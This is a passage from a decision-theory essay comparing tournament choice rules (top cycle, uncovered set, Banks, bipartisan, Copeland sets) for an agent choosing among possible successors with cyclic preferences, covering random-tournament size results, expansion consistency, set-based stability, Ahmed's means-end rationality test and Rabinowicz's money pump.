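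Even so, D is hard to defend as a successor. The agent prefers each of A, B and C to D, and would choose D only because its preferences among those three are strong. In Fishburn's theory, it would also prefer an equal-chance lottery over A, B and C to D, because the strong preferences among the three cancel out and it prefers each of them to D. The agent can avoid this problem by first finding the ordinary uncovered set and then applying Least Bad only to its members. This excludes D and any spoiled copy whose original is on the menu, and it still rejects the option that Patricia finds far worse than its rival.

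## How many candidates does each rule leave standing?

An agent may take any candidate its choice rule accepts, so a rule that accepts every candidate gives it no guidance. Theorists designed most of the rules that choose only from the top cycle to accept fewer candidates than the top cycle contains. But a rule that always accepts fewer candidates than another may still accept nearly all of them.

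### Menus that no neutral rule can narrow

A neutral rule has to accept every candidate in a three-candidate cycle, and the same is true of some larger menus. Suppose five candidates stand in a circle and each beats the next two clockwise. Moving every candidate one place round the circle leaves all the pairwise results unchanged, so a neutral rule that accepts one candidate must also accept its neighbour, and therefore all five. The same construction works for any odd number *n*, with each candidate beating the next (*n* − 1)/2. Brill and colleagues state the requirement exactly: a tournament solution must accept both X and Y or neither if some renaming of the candidates preserves every pairwise result and turns X into Y.

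The circle is a *regular* menu, one on which all candidates have the same number of wins. Not every regular menu is as symmetrical as the circle, but most rules still accept everyone. *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (Seedig 2015) compares the main rules and lists only three that can exclude a candidate from a regular menu: the Banks set, the tournament equilibrium set and the minimal extending set, a relative of the Banks set. The Copeland set accepts everyone because nobody has more wins than anyone else. The bipartisan set also accepts everyone. Each candidate beats as many others as it loses to, so a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance is unbeaten.

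Regular menus exist only for odd *n*, since (*n* − 1)/2 has to be a whole number. The Copeland set therefore always excludes someone when the number of candidates is even. So does the bipartisan set, because it always has an odd number of members. The uncovered set can still include everyone, and Seedig gives a menu of six on which it does.

### Preferences decided by coin flips

A perfect circle is a special case, so several authors have studied how large the choice sets usually are when a fair coin decides every pairwise preference. This makes all tournaments on *n* candidates equally likely.

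Moon and Moser proved in 1962 that the top cycle almost always accepts everyone from a large menu of this kind. The chance that it excludes anyone is easy to estimate. An exclusion requires a group that beats everyone outside it. The likeliest such group is either a single candidate that beats all the others or a group of all but one, where the one left out loses to everybody. A given candidate wins all its *n* − 1 comparisons with probability 1/2^(*n*−1), and loses them all with the same probability. With *n* candidates, the chance of an exclusion is therefore about

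2*n* / 2^(*n*−1) = *n* / 2^(*n*−2).

If each pairwise contest among ten candidates is equally likely to go either way, the probability that the top cycle excludes anyone is about 10/256, or 0.04. In about half of these cases, one candidate beats all the others and is the only one in the top cycle. In most of the rest, the top cycle excludes only a candidate who loses to everyone else.

The uncovered set needs somewhat larger menus before it stops excluding anyone. Suppose X beats Y. X fails to cover Y if some third candidate loses to Y and beats X, and a given third candidate does this with probability 1/4. So X covers Y with probability (3/4)^(*n*−2), and the expected number of covering pairs on the menu is

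*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × (3/4)^(*n*−2).

A similar calculation gives the average size of the uncovered set. For a candidate with *s* wins to be uncovered, each of the *n* − 1 − *s* candidates that beat it must lose to at least one of the *s* candidates it beats. This happens with probability (1 − 1/2^*s*)^(*n*−1−*s*). Averaging this over the possible values of *s* gives the chance that the candidate is uncovered.

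| Candidates | Chance that the top cycle excludes anyone | Expected covering pairs | Average size of the uncovered set | Average size of the bipartisan set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.00008 | 1.1 | 19.1 | 10 |
| 50 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | almost exactly 50 | 25 |

With ten candidates, there are on average 4.5 covering pairs but only 2.8 excluded candidates, because several candidates can cover the same one. With fifty, the chance that the uncovered set excludes any candidate is at most 0.001. Saile and Suksompong (2019) simulated 10,000 menus of each size in *Robust bounds on choosing from large tournaments* and also found that the uncovered set nearly always includes every candidate when there are about fifty or more.

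Some narrower rules do no better. Fey proved in *Choosing from a Large Tournament* that the Banks set contains every candidate in almost all large menus. A candidate X beats about half the menu, and Fey shows that this half contains many separate ordered groups, each with roughly log₂ *n* members. X belongs to the Banks set if, for at least one of these groups, no candidate beats both X and every member of the group. The probability that a given group meets this condition does not shrink as the menu grows, and the number of groups grows roughly as *n*/log *n*, so it becomes very unlikely that all of them fail.

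Fey also draws a more general conclusion from a theorem by Moulin. The theorem concerns rules that accept only the best candidate when there is one, ignore candidates' names, and accept a candidate from two combined menus whenever they accept that candidate from each menu separately. The uncovered set is the narrowest such rule, so every such rule must accept everyone from almost all large coin-flip menus.

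*The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments* (Scott and Fey, 2010) proves Fey's conjecture that the minimal covering set also accepts everyone. The proof rules out every covering set smaller than the whole menu. In a set with fewer than about √*n* members, a few members together beat all the rest, and some outsider almost certainly beats all of those few. This outsider reaches every member in at most two steps, so no member can cover it. Larger sets fail because, when an outsider joins a set of *m* members, a given member covers it with probability ½ × (3/4)^(*m*−1), which is tiny when *m* is large. Scott and Fey also mention computer experiments in which the tournament equilibrium set almost always accepted everyone.

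The bipartisan set behaves differently. Fisher and Reeves found the exact distribution of its size in 1995. It has *k* members with probability

C(*n*, *k*) / 2^(*n*−1) if *k* is odd, and 0 if *k* is even,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* candidates out of *n*. With ten candidates, it has five members 49% of the time and three or seven members 47% of the time. The average is always *n*/2.

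This average arises because reversing all of a candidate's pairwise results, while changing nothing else, always changes whether the bipartisan set accepts that candidate. In the three-candidate cycle, for example, the set accepts A, but after A's two results are reversed, B beats both A and C, and the set contains only B. When coin flips decide the results, the menus before and after the reversal are equally likely, so each candidate has a chance of exactly 1/2 of being accepted. In *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) call this property local reversal symmetry and use it to prove that no *stable* rule is more discriminating than the bipartisan set. A stable rule is roughly one whose choice never changes when unchosen candidates join or leave the menu.

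It is harder to say whether the agent has good reason to reject the half that the bipartisan set leaves out. On a large coin-flip menu, almost none of the rejected candidates is covered, so the agent can rarely point to an alternative that does at least as well against everyone. It can say only that each rejected candidate loses on average to the optimal lottery. Someone who doubts that a lottery can count against a successor will think the rule excludes too many candidates.

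The Copeland set is smaller still, usually with only one or two members, but Fey warns against giving its small size much weight. With 100 candidates, each has 49.5 wins on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the leader is usually only a win or two ahead of the runner-up. Fey shows that as the menu grows, this lead becomes negligible relative to the number of candidates. A couple of mistaken comparisons could therefore change the agent's choice.

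### Better and worse candidates

Coin flips describe one kind of agent fairly well. Rubinstein and Segal consider a decision maker who compares two options by drawing a fresh sample from each and preferring the higher one. An agent might similarly run two possible successors on one random task each and prefer whichever scores higher. If all the successors are equally good, every comparison is a coin flip, and the probability of a cycle running through all *n* of them approaches 1 as *n* grows. Accepting all of them does no harm in this case, since they are equally good. The agent could avoid the cycles by testing each successor once and reusing its score, which would produce an ordinary ranking.

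More often, some candidates are better than others and win more comparisons. Saile and Suksompong therefore let the probability of winning differ from pair to pair, requiring only that the comparisons are independent and that each candidate has at least a chance *p* of beating any other. They prove that the top cycle still almost always includes every candidate if *p* shrinks more slowly than 1/*n* as the number of candidates, *n*, grows.

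The reason is clearest when the candidates have an order of strength and the weaker one of any pair wins with probability *p* = *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of candidates. The strongest candidate then loses about *c* comparisons on average, and the weakest wins about *c*. The strongest loses none with probability of about e^(−*c*), in which case the top cycle contains only that candidate. The weakest wins none with the same probability, in which case the top cycle excludes it. The probability that neither happens is about (1 − e^(−*c*))². This is also the limiting probability that the top cycle contains every candidate, a result Saile and Suksompong credit to Łuczak and colleagues. It is 40% for *c* = 1 and 90% for *c* = 3. With 100 candidates, the weaker one of each pair therefore needs to win only about 3% of the time for the top cycle to exclude no one in about 90% of cases.

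The uncovered set keeps excluding candidates at higher upset rates than the top cycle does. A two-step chain from X to Y through a given third candidate exists with probability at least *p*², so the chance that all *n* − 2 possible chains are missing is at most (1 − *p*²)^(*n*−2). Saile and Suksompong use this bound to show that the uncovered set almost always includes everyone if *p* is above *c*√(log *n*/*n*) for some constant *c* greater than √2. If the weaker candidate wins with probability at most 0.6√(log *n*/*n*), the set almost always excludes someone. For 1,000 candidates, these thresholds are about 12% and 5%, and at 5% the top cycle still includes everyone.

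Excluding someone is a low standard, since a rule that drops one candidate out of 1,000 meets it. If *p* stays fixed while the menu grows, both rules eventually accept everyone. With *p* = 0.3, the uncovered set almost never excluded anyone from the simulated menus of 100 candidates. Saile and Suksompong also simulated a model in which upsets become rarer as the gap in strength widens. Even when the strongest candidate always beat the weakest, both rules eventually accepted everyone as the menu grew.

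All these results assume that the comparisons are independent, which is usually wrong for successors. If A beats B because it is faster and more accurate, A is also more likely to beat other slow and inaccurate candidates. Such correlations create covering pairs, which independent comparisons almost never produce on large menus.

### Candidates ranked on several criteria

When an agent compares candidates by counting the criteria that favor each one, its comparisons depend on one another, because each criterion ranks the whole menu. Three criteria can rank three candidates in 6³ = 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Random rankings therefore produce a cycle with probability 1/18, compared with 1/4 when a coin flip decides each comparison.

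Brandt and Seedig simulated larger cases, which Seedig's thesis reports in detail. They generated rankings by 51 voters, who can stand for 51 equally important criteria, and took the majority preference for each pair of candidates. In some runs all rankings were equally likely, and in others they clustered around a common ranking or came from voters' positions on a plane. On menus of ten or more candidates, every rule except the top cycle excluded at least 75% of the candidates on average, for all reasonable settings of the models. The rules that choose from within the uncovered set differed much less in how many candidates they kept than the coin-flip theorems would suggest, and Seedig concludes that people should choose between these rules on other grounds.

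Real data look even more orderly. Seedig examined 354 tournaments from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and 345 of them had a best candidate. In the other nine, which had up to 242 candidates, the uncovered set never contained more than four.

Averages like these can make the rules look more useful than they are to an agent with no best candidate. Whenever a best candidate exists, every rule accepts it alone, which pulls the average down. Suppose that 80% of ten-candidate menus have a best candidate and that a rule accepts 2.5 candidates on average. It must then accept an average of 8.5 on the other 20%. Seedig's comparison shows that this matters most for the top cycle, which was almost as large on average as the choice set of a rule that accepts the best candidate if there is one and everyone otherwise. So when there is no best candidate, the top cycle usually excludes very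 few.

An agent that finds the uncovered set too large can keep only the candidates with the largest margin of victory, meaning those that would stay accepted after the most reversals. This margin measures how safely a rule accepts a candidate, not how much the agent likes it. When Brill and colleagues tried this method on similar simulated menus of 5 to 30 candidates, it left about 2 candidates on coin-flip menus and about 1.4 on menus built from voters' rankings, and neither number grew with menu size. Applied to the top cycle, the same method left a single candidate about 73% of the time and usually a large set otherwise.

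### Candidates in a space of features

Successors may also differ by degrees, for instance in memory use and caution. Suppose each design is a point on a plane and each of three criteria has an ideal point. A design does better on a criterion the closer it is to that criterion's ideal point, and the agent prefers whichever of two designs does better on at least two criteria. If the three ideal points form a triangle, the top cycle contains the whole plane.

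This is because any design X can be mirrored in the line through two of the ideal points, and the mirror image is exactly as close to both points as X is. A design just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both, so it beats X. Mirroring in each side of the triangle in turn flips the plane and shifts it a fixed distance in one direction. By repeating these steps, stopping just short of each mirror image, the agent can move arbitrarily far from all three ideal points, with each design beating the one before. For any design T, the agent eventually gets to a design far enough away that T beats it. So any T reaches any X.

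Fey credits McKelvey with the general theorem, published in 1976, that the top cycle in such spaces almost always contains every alternative. McKelvey later showed that this is not true of the uncovered set. In the example, every uncovered design lies within the triangle. For any design F outside it, some point G on the triangle's edge is closer than F to all three ideals, so G beats F. G also beats every design that F beats, because F must be closer than that design to two of the ideals, and G is closer still to those two. G therefore covers F.

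If the agent lists its designs on a fine grid, the uncovered region may still contain many of them. But these designs are compromises between the three ideals, while the top cycle includes designs that are terrible by every criterion. Fey also mentions simulations by De Donder in which the uncovered set and the bipartisan set narrowed the choice sharply for preferences of this kind. These results are consistent with the coin-flip theorems, because almost no large tournament produced by coin flips could come from positions in such a space.

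### Many versions of one candidate

The top cycle and the uncovered set differ most in size when the agent lists many versions of one program, as with the thousand variants of A described earlier. Suppose the menu contains B, C and *k* versions of A, each a little worse than the one before. Every version of A beats B, B beats C, and C beats every version of A. The top cycle then has *k* + 2 members, and the uncovered set has three: B, C and the best version of A.

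An agent that picks at random from the top cycle then takes a needlessly inferior version with probability (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 2). This probability rises as the agent lists more spoiled copies, reaching 97% at *k* = 100. If the agent picks from the uncovered set instead, the probability is zero for every *k*.

The Copeland set contains two candidates if *k* is at least 2, because the best version of A and C have *k* wins each, while B has only one. With *k* = 2, the menu is A, B, C and A′. Seedig computed all the main rules on every tournament of up to ten candidates, about ten million tournaments, and found that the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Copeland set first differ at four candidates. His example is the same menu with different letters. The Banks, minimal covering, bipartisan and tournament equilibrium sets agree with the uncovered set on every menu of four or fewer candidates,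 so an agent with a short menu often doesn't need to choose between these narrower rules.

The uncovered set stays this small only if the agent can order the versions of A. If the agent compares the *k* versions by coin flip, they form a random menu, and for large *k* the uncovered set will almost always include all of them along with B and C.

### What a low rate of cycles implies

The top cycle can be large even when an agent has few preference cycles. On the menu with *k* versions of A, a group of three forms a cycle only if it contains B, C and one version of A, so there are *k* such groups. With *k* = 98, the menu has 100 candidates and 161,700 groups of three, of which about 0.06% are cyclic, yet the top cycle contains all 100 candidates. The agent's preferences differ from a perfect ranking (C, then the versions of A from best to worst, then B) only in that B beats C.

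For the uncovered set, a low rate of cycles does help. Suppose that *t* groups of three are cyclic and *u* candidates are uncovered. Whenever some Y beats an uncovered candidate X, there must be a Z that X beats and that beats Y, so the three form a cycle. X therefore belongs to at least as many cycles as it has losses. The uncovered candidates have at least *u*(*u* − 1)/2 losses between them, counting only their comparisons with one another, and each cycle contains at most three of them. It follows that

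*u*(*u* − 1) ≤ 6*t*.

A menu of 20 candidates has 1,140 groups of three. If 1% of these are cyclic, *t* is about 11 and at most eight candidates are uncovered. If only one group is cyclic, at most three candidates are uncovered, and all three are uncovered when the menu is just a three-candidate cycle.

In the study of 20 language models described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that cycles among questions were rarer in more capable models. If the study measured settled preferences, rarer cycles would lower the limit on the size of these models' uncovered sets, but their top cycles could still contain every option.

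Some measured cycles may also come from noise. Rubinstein and Segal prove that comparing three options by fresh samples can produce a cycle with a probability of up to 8/27, or about 30%. In their example, applied here to successors, A scores 4 on a third of its tasks and 1 on the rest, B scores 3 on two-thirds of its tasks and 0 on the rest, and C always scores 2. All three average 2, so an agent that cared only about average performance would be indifferent between them, but it would record a cycle 8 times out of 27 if it compared each pair on a single fresh task. Repeating the comparisons would help to separate accidental cycles from settled preferences, but it would not remove every cycle here. B beats C two times in three, C beats A two times in three, and A beats B five times in nine, so an agent that preferred the more frequent winner of each pair would have a real cycle.

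### Infinite menus

Each rule is guaranteed to accept a candidate only if the menu is finite. Suppose an agent can always write a slightly better version of itself, so that the menu is A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on without end, and each version beats all the earlier ones. There is no cycle, but also no best candidate. No version reaches the later ones, so the top cycle is empty. Each version covers all the earlier ones, so the uncovered set is empty too.

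Suppose we add B and C, and every version of A beats B, B beats C, and C beats every version of A. Every candidate now reaches every other, so the top cycle contains the whole infinite menu. The uncovered set contains only B and C, because the next version of A always covers the one before it. On a finite menu, an agent that rejects a covered candidate can always name an uncovered one that covers it. Here it can't, because neither B nor C covers any version of A. If the agent applies the rule again to B and C, only B remains, although every version of A beats B.

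The problem arises because the sequence has no end. If the versions approach a limit that is itself available and beats them all, the limit covers them and remains a candidate alongside B and C. An agent choosing from a continuous range of designs should therefore include the end points of that range. If there is no limit, the agent has to stop somewhere, for example at the best version it can write within a fixed time.

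There are finitely many programs of limited length, but there may be too many to search. A program with just 30 on-off settings has about a billion versions and more than 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of versions to compare, so an agent would have to choose from a sample. It could reject a candidate as soon as it found another that covers it within the sample, but this could be a mistake, because an option outside the sample might beat the covering candidate and lose to the rejected one. Rejecting a plainly spoiled copy doesn't carry this risk, because the agent knows without checking that the defect brings no new wins.

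### The rules side by side

The table gives the number of candidates each rule accepts from three kinds of finite menu. In the middle column, *k* is at least 2. The last column describes almost all large menus.

| Rule | Circle of *n* (odd) | *k* versions of A, with B and C | *n* candidates compared by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | *n* | *k* + 2 | *n* |
| Uncovered | *n* | 3 | *n* |
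| Banks | *n* | 3 | *n* |
| Minimal covering | *n* | 3 | *n* |
| Tournament equilibrium | *n* | 3 | *n* in experiments, without a proof |
| Bipartisan | *n* | 3 | about *n*/2 |
| Copeland | *n* | 2 | usually 1 or 2 |

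## Which rules stay consistent when the menu changes or the choice comes in stages?

An agent rarely chooses its successor from a complete and fixed list. It may think of new candidates after drawing up a shortlist, lose one it was counting on, or have to choose hardware before choosing a program to run on it. Contraction consistency requires that an option chosen from a list still be chosen when other options are removed. An agent that follows its pairwise preferences can't meet this condition when those preferences form a cycle. It can still meet weaker conditions, and which ones it meets depends on the rule it uses to choose.

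### When two menus become one

*Expansion consistency*, also known as Sen's property γ, requires that a candidate chosen from each of two menus stay chosen when the menus merge:

if x is in C(M) and x is in C(N), then x is in C(M ∪ N).

Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, recall Sen's 1971 theorem that a rule satisfies both contraction and expansion consistency exactly when it always accepts the options that are unbeaten under some fixed relation. An agent with cyclic preferences must give up contraction consistency, but it can keep expansion consistency.

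If the top cycle selects X from menu M and from menu N, it also selects X from the merged menu, because the chains of pairwise preferences that link X to every other candidate on M and N still exist. The same is true of the uncovered set, which requires chains of at most two steps, because merging the menus does not lengthen them.

The narrower rules do not keep it. The five-candidate menu on which the uncovered set accepts D gives an example. There, D loses to A and C but beats B and E. Two smaller menus that contain D are both cycles:

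- On {A, D, E}, A beats D, D beats E, and E beats A.
- On {B, C, D}, D beats B, B beats C, and C beats D.

A neutral rule accepts all three candidates from each menu, so it accepts D from both. Expansion consistency then requires it to accept D from the full menu of five, but the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set accept only A, B and C.

The same construction works for any uncovered candidate X. If X beats another candidate Y, a rule that follows pairwise preferences accepts X from {X, Y}. If Y beats X, some Z loses to X and beats Y, so the three form a cycle and a neutral rule accepts X from {X, Y, Z}. Together these menus contain every candidate, so a rule that is also expansion-consistent must accept X from the full menu. No such rule can therefore be narrower than the uncovered set, which is Moulin's theorem. The Banks and Copeland sets can be narrower, so they fail expansion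 consistency. For example, the Copeland set accepts B from {A, B, C} and {A′, B, C}, which are both cycles, but rejects B from {A, B, C, A′}.

A defender of the minimal covering set can reply that A fails to cover D only because D beats E, and that this win stops counting once the merged menu adds C, because C covers E.

### When rejected candidates come and go

Expansion consistency follows one candidate at a time. Brandt and Harrenstein also propose a condition on the choice set as a whole. A rule has *set-based stability* if, for all menus M and N and every set X that lies within both,

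C(M) = X and C(N) = X if and only if C(M ∪ N) = X.

The right-to-left direction of this condition means that removing rejected candidates never changes the choice. The left-to-right direction means that if two menus give the same choice set, their union gives that set too.

Even without neutrality, this condition forces an agent that follows its pairwise preferences to accept all of A, B and C. If it accepted only A, it would still have to accept A after removing the rejected B, although it prefers C to A. If it accepted A and B, it would still have to accept both after removing the rejected C, although it prefers A to B. The same argument rules out accepting any other single option or pair.

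The uncovered set fails the condition because it excludes E from the five candidates, and removing E from the menu causes D to be excluded too. The Banks set is the same as the uncovered set on both menus, so it also fails. The Copeland set of {A, B, C, A′} contains A and C, but it contains only C once B and A′ are removed from the menu.

The top cycle passes. Its members beat every outsider and are linked to one another by chains of wins within the set, so adding or removing outsiders that lose to every member doesn't change it. The bipartisan set also passes. Its optimal lottery never picks a rejected candidate, so the lottery remains unbeaten when some of those candidates are removed. If two menus have the same bipartisan set, they have the same optimal lottery. No candidate on either menu beats that lottery, so it is also optimal on the merged menu. Brandt and colleagues report in *On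 the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* that the minimal covering set passes too.

| Rule | Expansion consistency | Set-based stability |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Yes | Yes |
| Uncovered | Yes | No |
| Banks | No | No |
| Minimal covering | No | Yes |
| Bipartisan | No | Yes |
| Copeland | No | No |

The top cycle is the only one of the six rules that passes both tests. Its two generalizations, the Schwartz set and the Smith set, differ when the agent has no preference between some candidates. Suppose E beats F and F beats G, but the agent has no preference between E and G. The Schwartz set contains only E, but if the agent removes the rejected candidate F, it becomes E and G. Brandt and Harrenstein prove that every rule fails in this way if it accepts exactly the unbeaten candidates whenever there are any. The Smith set is stable, and it accepts all three candidates from the full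 menu.

Stability also limits how few candidates a rule can accept. Brandt and colleagues prove that if a stable, neutral rule rejects X, it must accept X when all of X's pairwise results are reversed. The bipartisan set has this property. If a fair coin flip decides each pairwise result, a stable, neutral rule therefore accepts at least half the candidates on average.

To prove this, they suppose that a stable rule rejects X both before and after the reversal. They take two copies of all the other candidates and arrange the preferences between the copies so that each candidate faces the opposite copy just as X faced the others, either before or after the reversal. If any one candidate from the second copy is added to the first, the rule rejects it. By stability, the rule must still choose only from the first copy when the whole second copy is added. The same argument with the copies exchanged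 shows that it must choose only from the second, which is a contradiction because the copies have no members in common.

Stability lets an agent with a long list of possible successors delete each rejected candidate from memory without checking whether the deletion has changed the status of the rest. Brandt and Harrenstein also show that the removal half of the condition holds exactly when the agent chooses as if it had a preference relation over *sets* of candidates and always took its favourite set. This restores a kind of maximising, but the agent will become only one candidate, and a preference over sets does not determine which one.

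Stability also doesn't help when an accepted candidate disappears. If the agent accepts A, B and C, settles on A and then loses access to B, only C is still acceptable. Choosing in stages constantly raises this problem, because each decision can remove candidates the agent was willing to take.

### A standard for choices in stages

Ahmed's *Rational choice* offers a test for such cases. A *decision tree* T is a choice among options, each of which is either a final outcome or a further choice. T* is the set of all the outcomes in the tree, and C*(T) is the set of outcomes an agent may reach if it applies its rule C at every stage. The rule is *means-end rational* if, for every tree T,

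C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

It must therefore be impossible for the agent to end up with an option that it would have rejected in a single choice from all the options in the tree.

Ahmed illustrates a failure with a guest who always takes the larger of two amounts of wine but wants exactly one glass when choosing among none, one and two. At a party, the host offers one glass and, if the guest accepts it, a second. A guest who refuses the first glass gets none. One who accepts it then chooses between one glass and two, and takes two. Either way, the guest does not end up with exactly one glass, though that option was available throughout.

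Ahmed argues that one could talk someone out of a rule that is not means-end rational by appealing only to values they already hold. Their own choices may lead to an outcome they want to avoid, even though nothing outside their control brings it about. If a rule is means-end rational, no decision tree can provide an argument of this kind. An outsider may dislike the result, but the agent can reply that they would have accepted it from the start.

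A further argument concerns agents that can predict their own choices. Ahmed calls a rule *foresighted* if it chooses an option that leads only to outcomes the agent would accept from the whole tree, whenever such an option exists. Suppose the agent's rule may lead it through T to an outcome it rejects from T*, and the agent can either enter T or be bound to some outcome z that it accepts from T*. Since z was already in the tree, this choice adds no new outcome, so the agent accepts and rejects the same ones as before. Binding leads only to z, while entering T may lead to the rejected outcome, so a foresighted agent strictly prefers to be bound, just as the guest would ask the host to stop at one glass.

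Ahmed says informally that such an agent would pay to bind itself, but the proof covers only free binding. If the agent paid a fee, it would get a spoiled copy of z, and if its rule rejects spoiled copies, it would find that outcome unacceptable too. It would need some further reason to prefer the small loss from the fee to whatever it might lose in the tree.

This test is weaker than Hammond's older one, which requires C*(T) to equal C(T*), so that the outcomes an agent may reach depend only on what the tree contains and not on its shape. An agent that follows cyclic preferences cannot pass Hammond's test. If it accepts A from {A, B, C}, it will still never reach A in a tree whose branches are {A, C} and {B, C}, because A appears only alongside C, which it prefers to A. Ahmed questions whether this is a problem. He gives the example of a hiring committee that has three equally suitable candidates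 and first eliminates the one whose name comes last in the alphabet. The committee can no longer appoint someone it found acceptable, but it is certain to appoint someone suitable, which was all it wanted.

### What the standard asks of a choice rule

The test mentions every possible tree, but Ahmed reduces it to a condition on single choices among outcomes. Take any menu M and divide it into parts, which may overlap but must together contain everything on M. There must always be at least one part P such that

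C(P) ⊆ C(M).

The condition is necessary because, if the agent might choose something from each part that it would reject from M, it can face a tree in which it must first pick a part and then a candidate from that part. Whichever part it picks, it may end up with something it would have rejected from M. Conversely, if the condition holds for every menu, the agent can always find a safe way through a tree. At each stage, it can pick a branch where anything it would choose from that branch's outcomes is also something it would choose from all the outcomes still available. Whatever it takes from the final menu is then something it would have accepted at the outset.

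In the three-candidate cycle, an agent that accepts only A from {A, B, C} fails the condition, because when the menu is divided into {A, C} and {B, C}, it takes C from the first part and B from the second. An agent that accepts both A and B passes, because every division has a part that contains B, and from any such part the agent takes only A or B. Accepting two candidates is therefore enough to meet the means-end standard, and the requirement to accept all three comes from neutrality or set-based stability.

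Ahmed also proves that his standard implies expansion consistency. Suppose the rule chooses X from both M and N. M and N are parts of M ∪ N, so by his standard, the rule chooses from one of them only what it would choose from M ∪ N. Since it chooses X from both, it must also choose X from M ∪ N.

Together with the table, this excludes the Banks, minimal covering, bipartisan and Copeland sets, leaving the top cycle and the uncovered set. In the example with D, an agent that uses the minimal covering set and must first choose between the lists {A, D, E} and {B, C, D} may end up with D whichever list it takes, although it would have rejected D when choosing from all five candidates at once.

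### Why the top cycle passes

Let M be a menu divided into parts. The top cycle of M is not empty, so some part P contains at least one of its members. Let Q be the set of all top-cycle members in P.

1. Every member of Q beats every other candidate in P, because members of the top cycle beat all outsiders.
2. Q is therefore a dominant set within P.
3. The top cycle of P is the smallest dominant set within P, so it lies inside Q.
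4. Everything the rule accepts from P therefore belongs to the top cycle of M.

An agent that uses the top cycle needs very little foresight. It will end up with a member of the original top cycle as long as it never enters a branch that contains no such member.

The proof uses only dominance, so it also works for the Smith set on menus with ties or gaps. The Schwartz set fails on such menus. In the example with E, F and G, it accepts only E from the full menu. If the menu is divided into {E, G} and {F, G}, the agent may take G from the first part and takes F from the second, so either part can lead it to a successor it rejects from the full menu. This happens even though the menu contains no cycle. An agent that cannot compare some of its successors may therefore defeat itself by using the Schwartz set, even if it has good reasons for rejecting F and G.

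A rule that accepts every candidate from every menu also passes the test, so passing alone is only weak support for a rule. The top cycle passes partly because it accepts so many candidates, including A′.

### A menu of six

The uncovered set rejects A′ and is expansion consistent, but it fails Ahmed's test. The following derivation, which does not appear in his paper, covers every rule that combines two features:

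- From a pair, it accepts only the candidate the agent prefers.
- It never accepts a spoiled copy when the original is on the menu.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and each option has a spoiled copy, labeled A′, B′, and C′. Each copy loses to its original but does as well as the original in every other comparison. For example, A′ beats both B and B′ and loses to both C and C′.

Suppose the agent has to choose a hardware platform first and a program second. Each platform runs one program properly and another with a defect:

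| Platform | Runs properly | Runs with a defect | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C′ | C′, because it beats A |
| 2 | B | A′ | A′, because it beats B |
| 3 | C | B′ | B′, because it beats C |

The three platforms together offer all six candidates, and from those six the agent would accept only A, B or C. But whichever platform it picks, it ends up with a spoiled copy, which it would reject if choosing from all six. On platform 1, for instance, it becomes C′, although C itself runs properly on platform 3. So no rule with these two features is means-end rational.

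Each original covers its copy on this menu because A beats A′ and both candidates that A′ beats, and the same holds for B and C. The result therefore applies to the uncovered set and to every rule that chooses from within it. These rules fail because they reject all three copies from the full menu, while pairwise preference selects a copy from each part.

Five candidates are enough for a neutral rule. We can leave out C′ and divide the rest into {A, C, B′} and {B, A′}. The first part is a cycle, so the rule accepts B′ along with A and C. From the second part it accepts A′. The agent is certain to end up with a spoiled copy on the larger menu, but here it might get A or C from the first part.

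The derivation assumes that the agent chooses from {A, C′} the same way regardless of how it came to face that pair. An agent that remembers C was available could refuse C′ for that reason and take A, a successor it found acceptable at the start. But the agent prefers C′ to A, so it would be acting against its preference because of an option it can no longer have.

An agent that doesn't use memory and follows its pairwise preferences has two options left. It can use a rule such as the top cycle, which accepts all six candidates, but then it is willing to take A′ even in a single choice that includes A. Or it can reject spoiled copies, in which case it may face a decision tree where its own later choices leave it with one.

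An agent might try to combine the two by treating the whole top cycle as acceptable but always taking an uncovered candidate when it chooses directly. Whether this helps depends on what a choice set contains. For Ahmed, it contains the options the agent might actually take, so an agent that would never take A′ directly has rejected A′ and still fails the test. If the choice set instead contains the options the agent judges permissible, the agent passes, because it ends up with one of those options, though with a defect it could have avoided.

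### Rabinowicz's money pump

An agent can escape the simple money pump by seeing where the trades lead and refusing them, which Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls the foresight response. Rabinowicz designed a pump in 2000 that exploits an agent because it looks ahead. In Ahmed's version, Alice prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. On each of three mornings she may trade what she has for the thing she prefers to it, at a cost of one cent. Her final holding depends only on how many trades she makes:

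| Trades | Final holding |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C, less 1 cent |
| 2 | B, less 2 cents |
| 3 | A, less 3 cents |

The cents are too small to change her preferences among A, B and C, so she prefers each line of the table to the one above it. She will therefore trade on the third morning, whatever she holds. On the second morning she knows this and sees that trading will leave her one line further down than refusing would, so she trades. The same reasoning applies on the first morning. She makes all three trades and ends up with A minus three cents, when she could have kept A and paid nothing.

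Ahmed calls this way of reasoning *sophisticated* and contrasts it with *holistic* reasoning. A sophisticated Alice predicts where each option would lead and compares those results as if they were the only possibilities. A holistic Alice asks which outcomes are acceptable given everything still available. On the first morning, every outcome is acceptable except A less three cents. If she trades, the remaining outcomes are C less one cent, B less two cents and A less three cents. These form a cycle in which all three are acceptable, so she might end up with A less three cents, the one outcome she wants to avoid. She can't end up with it if she declines, so she declines.

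The four outcomes are the familiar menu of A, B, C and A′, with the three cents as the defect in A′. The uncovered set meets Ahmed's standard on this menu. It excludes only A′ from the full menu, and however the menu is divided, some part contains A. The uncovered set of any part that contains A also excludes A′. Alice moves to such a part when she declines the first trade.

For an agent whose choices meet the usual consistency conditions, the two ways of reasoning agree, which may be why sophisticated reasoning seems compulsory. Ahmed sees no argument that would persuade a holistic Alice to adopt it, since it leads her to the one outcome everyone agrees is a mistake. He treats Quinn's self-torturer similarly, in a version with 100 weekly steps. Sophisticated reasoning leads the self-torturer to constant agony. But some means-end rational rule lets him prefer each setting to the one below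 while rejecting the highest setting at the outset, and under any such rule he stops before the end.

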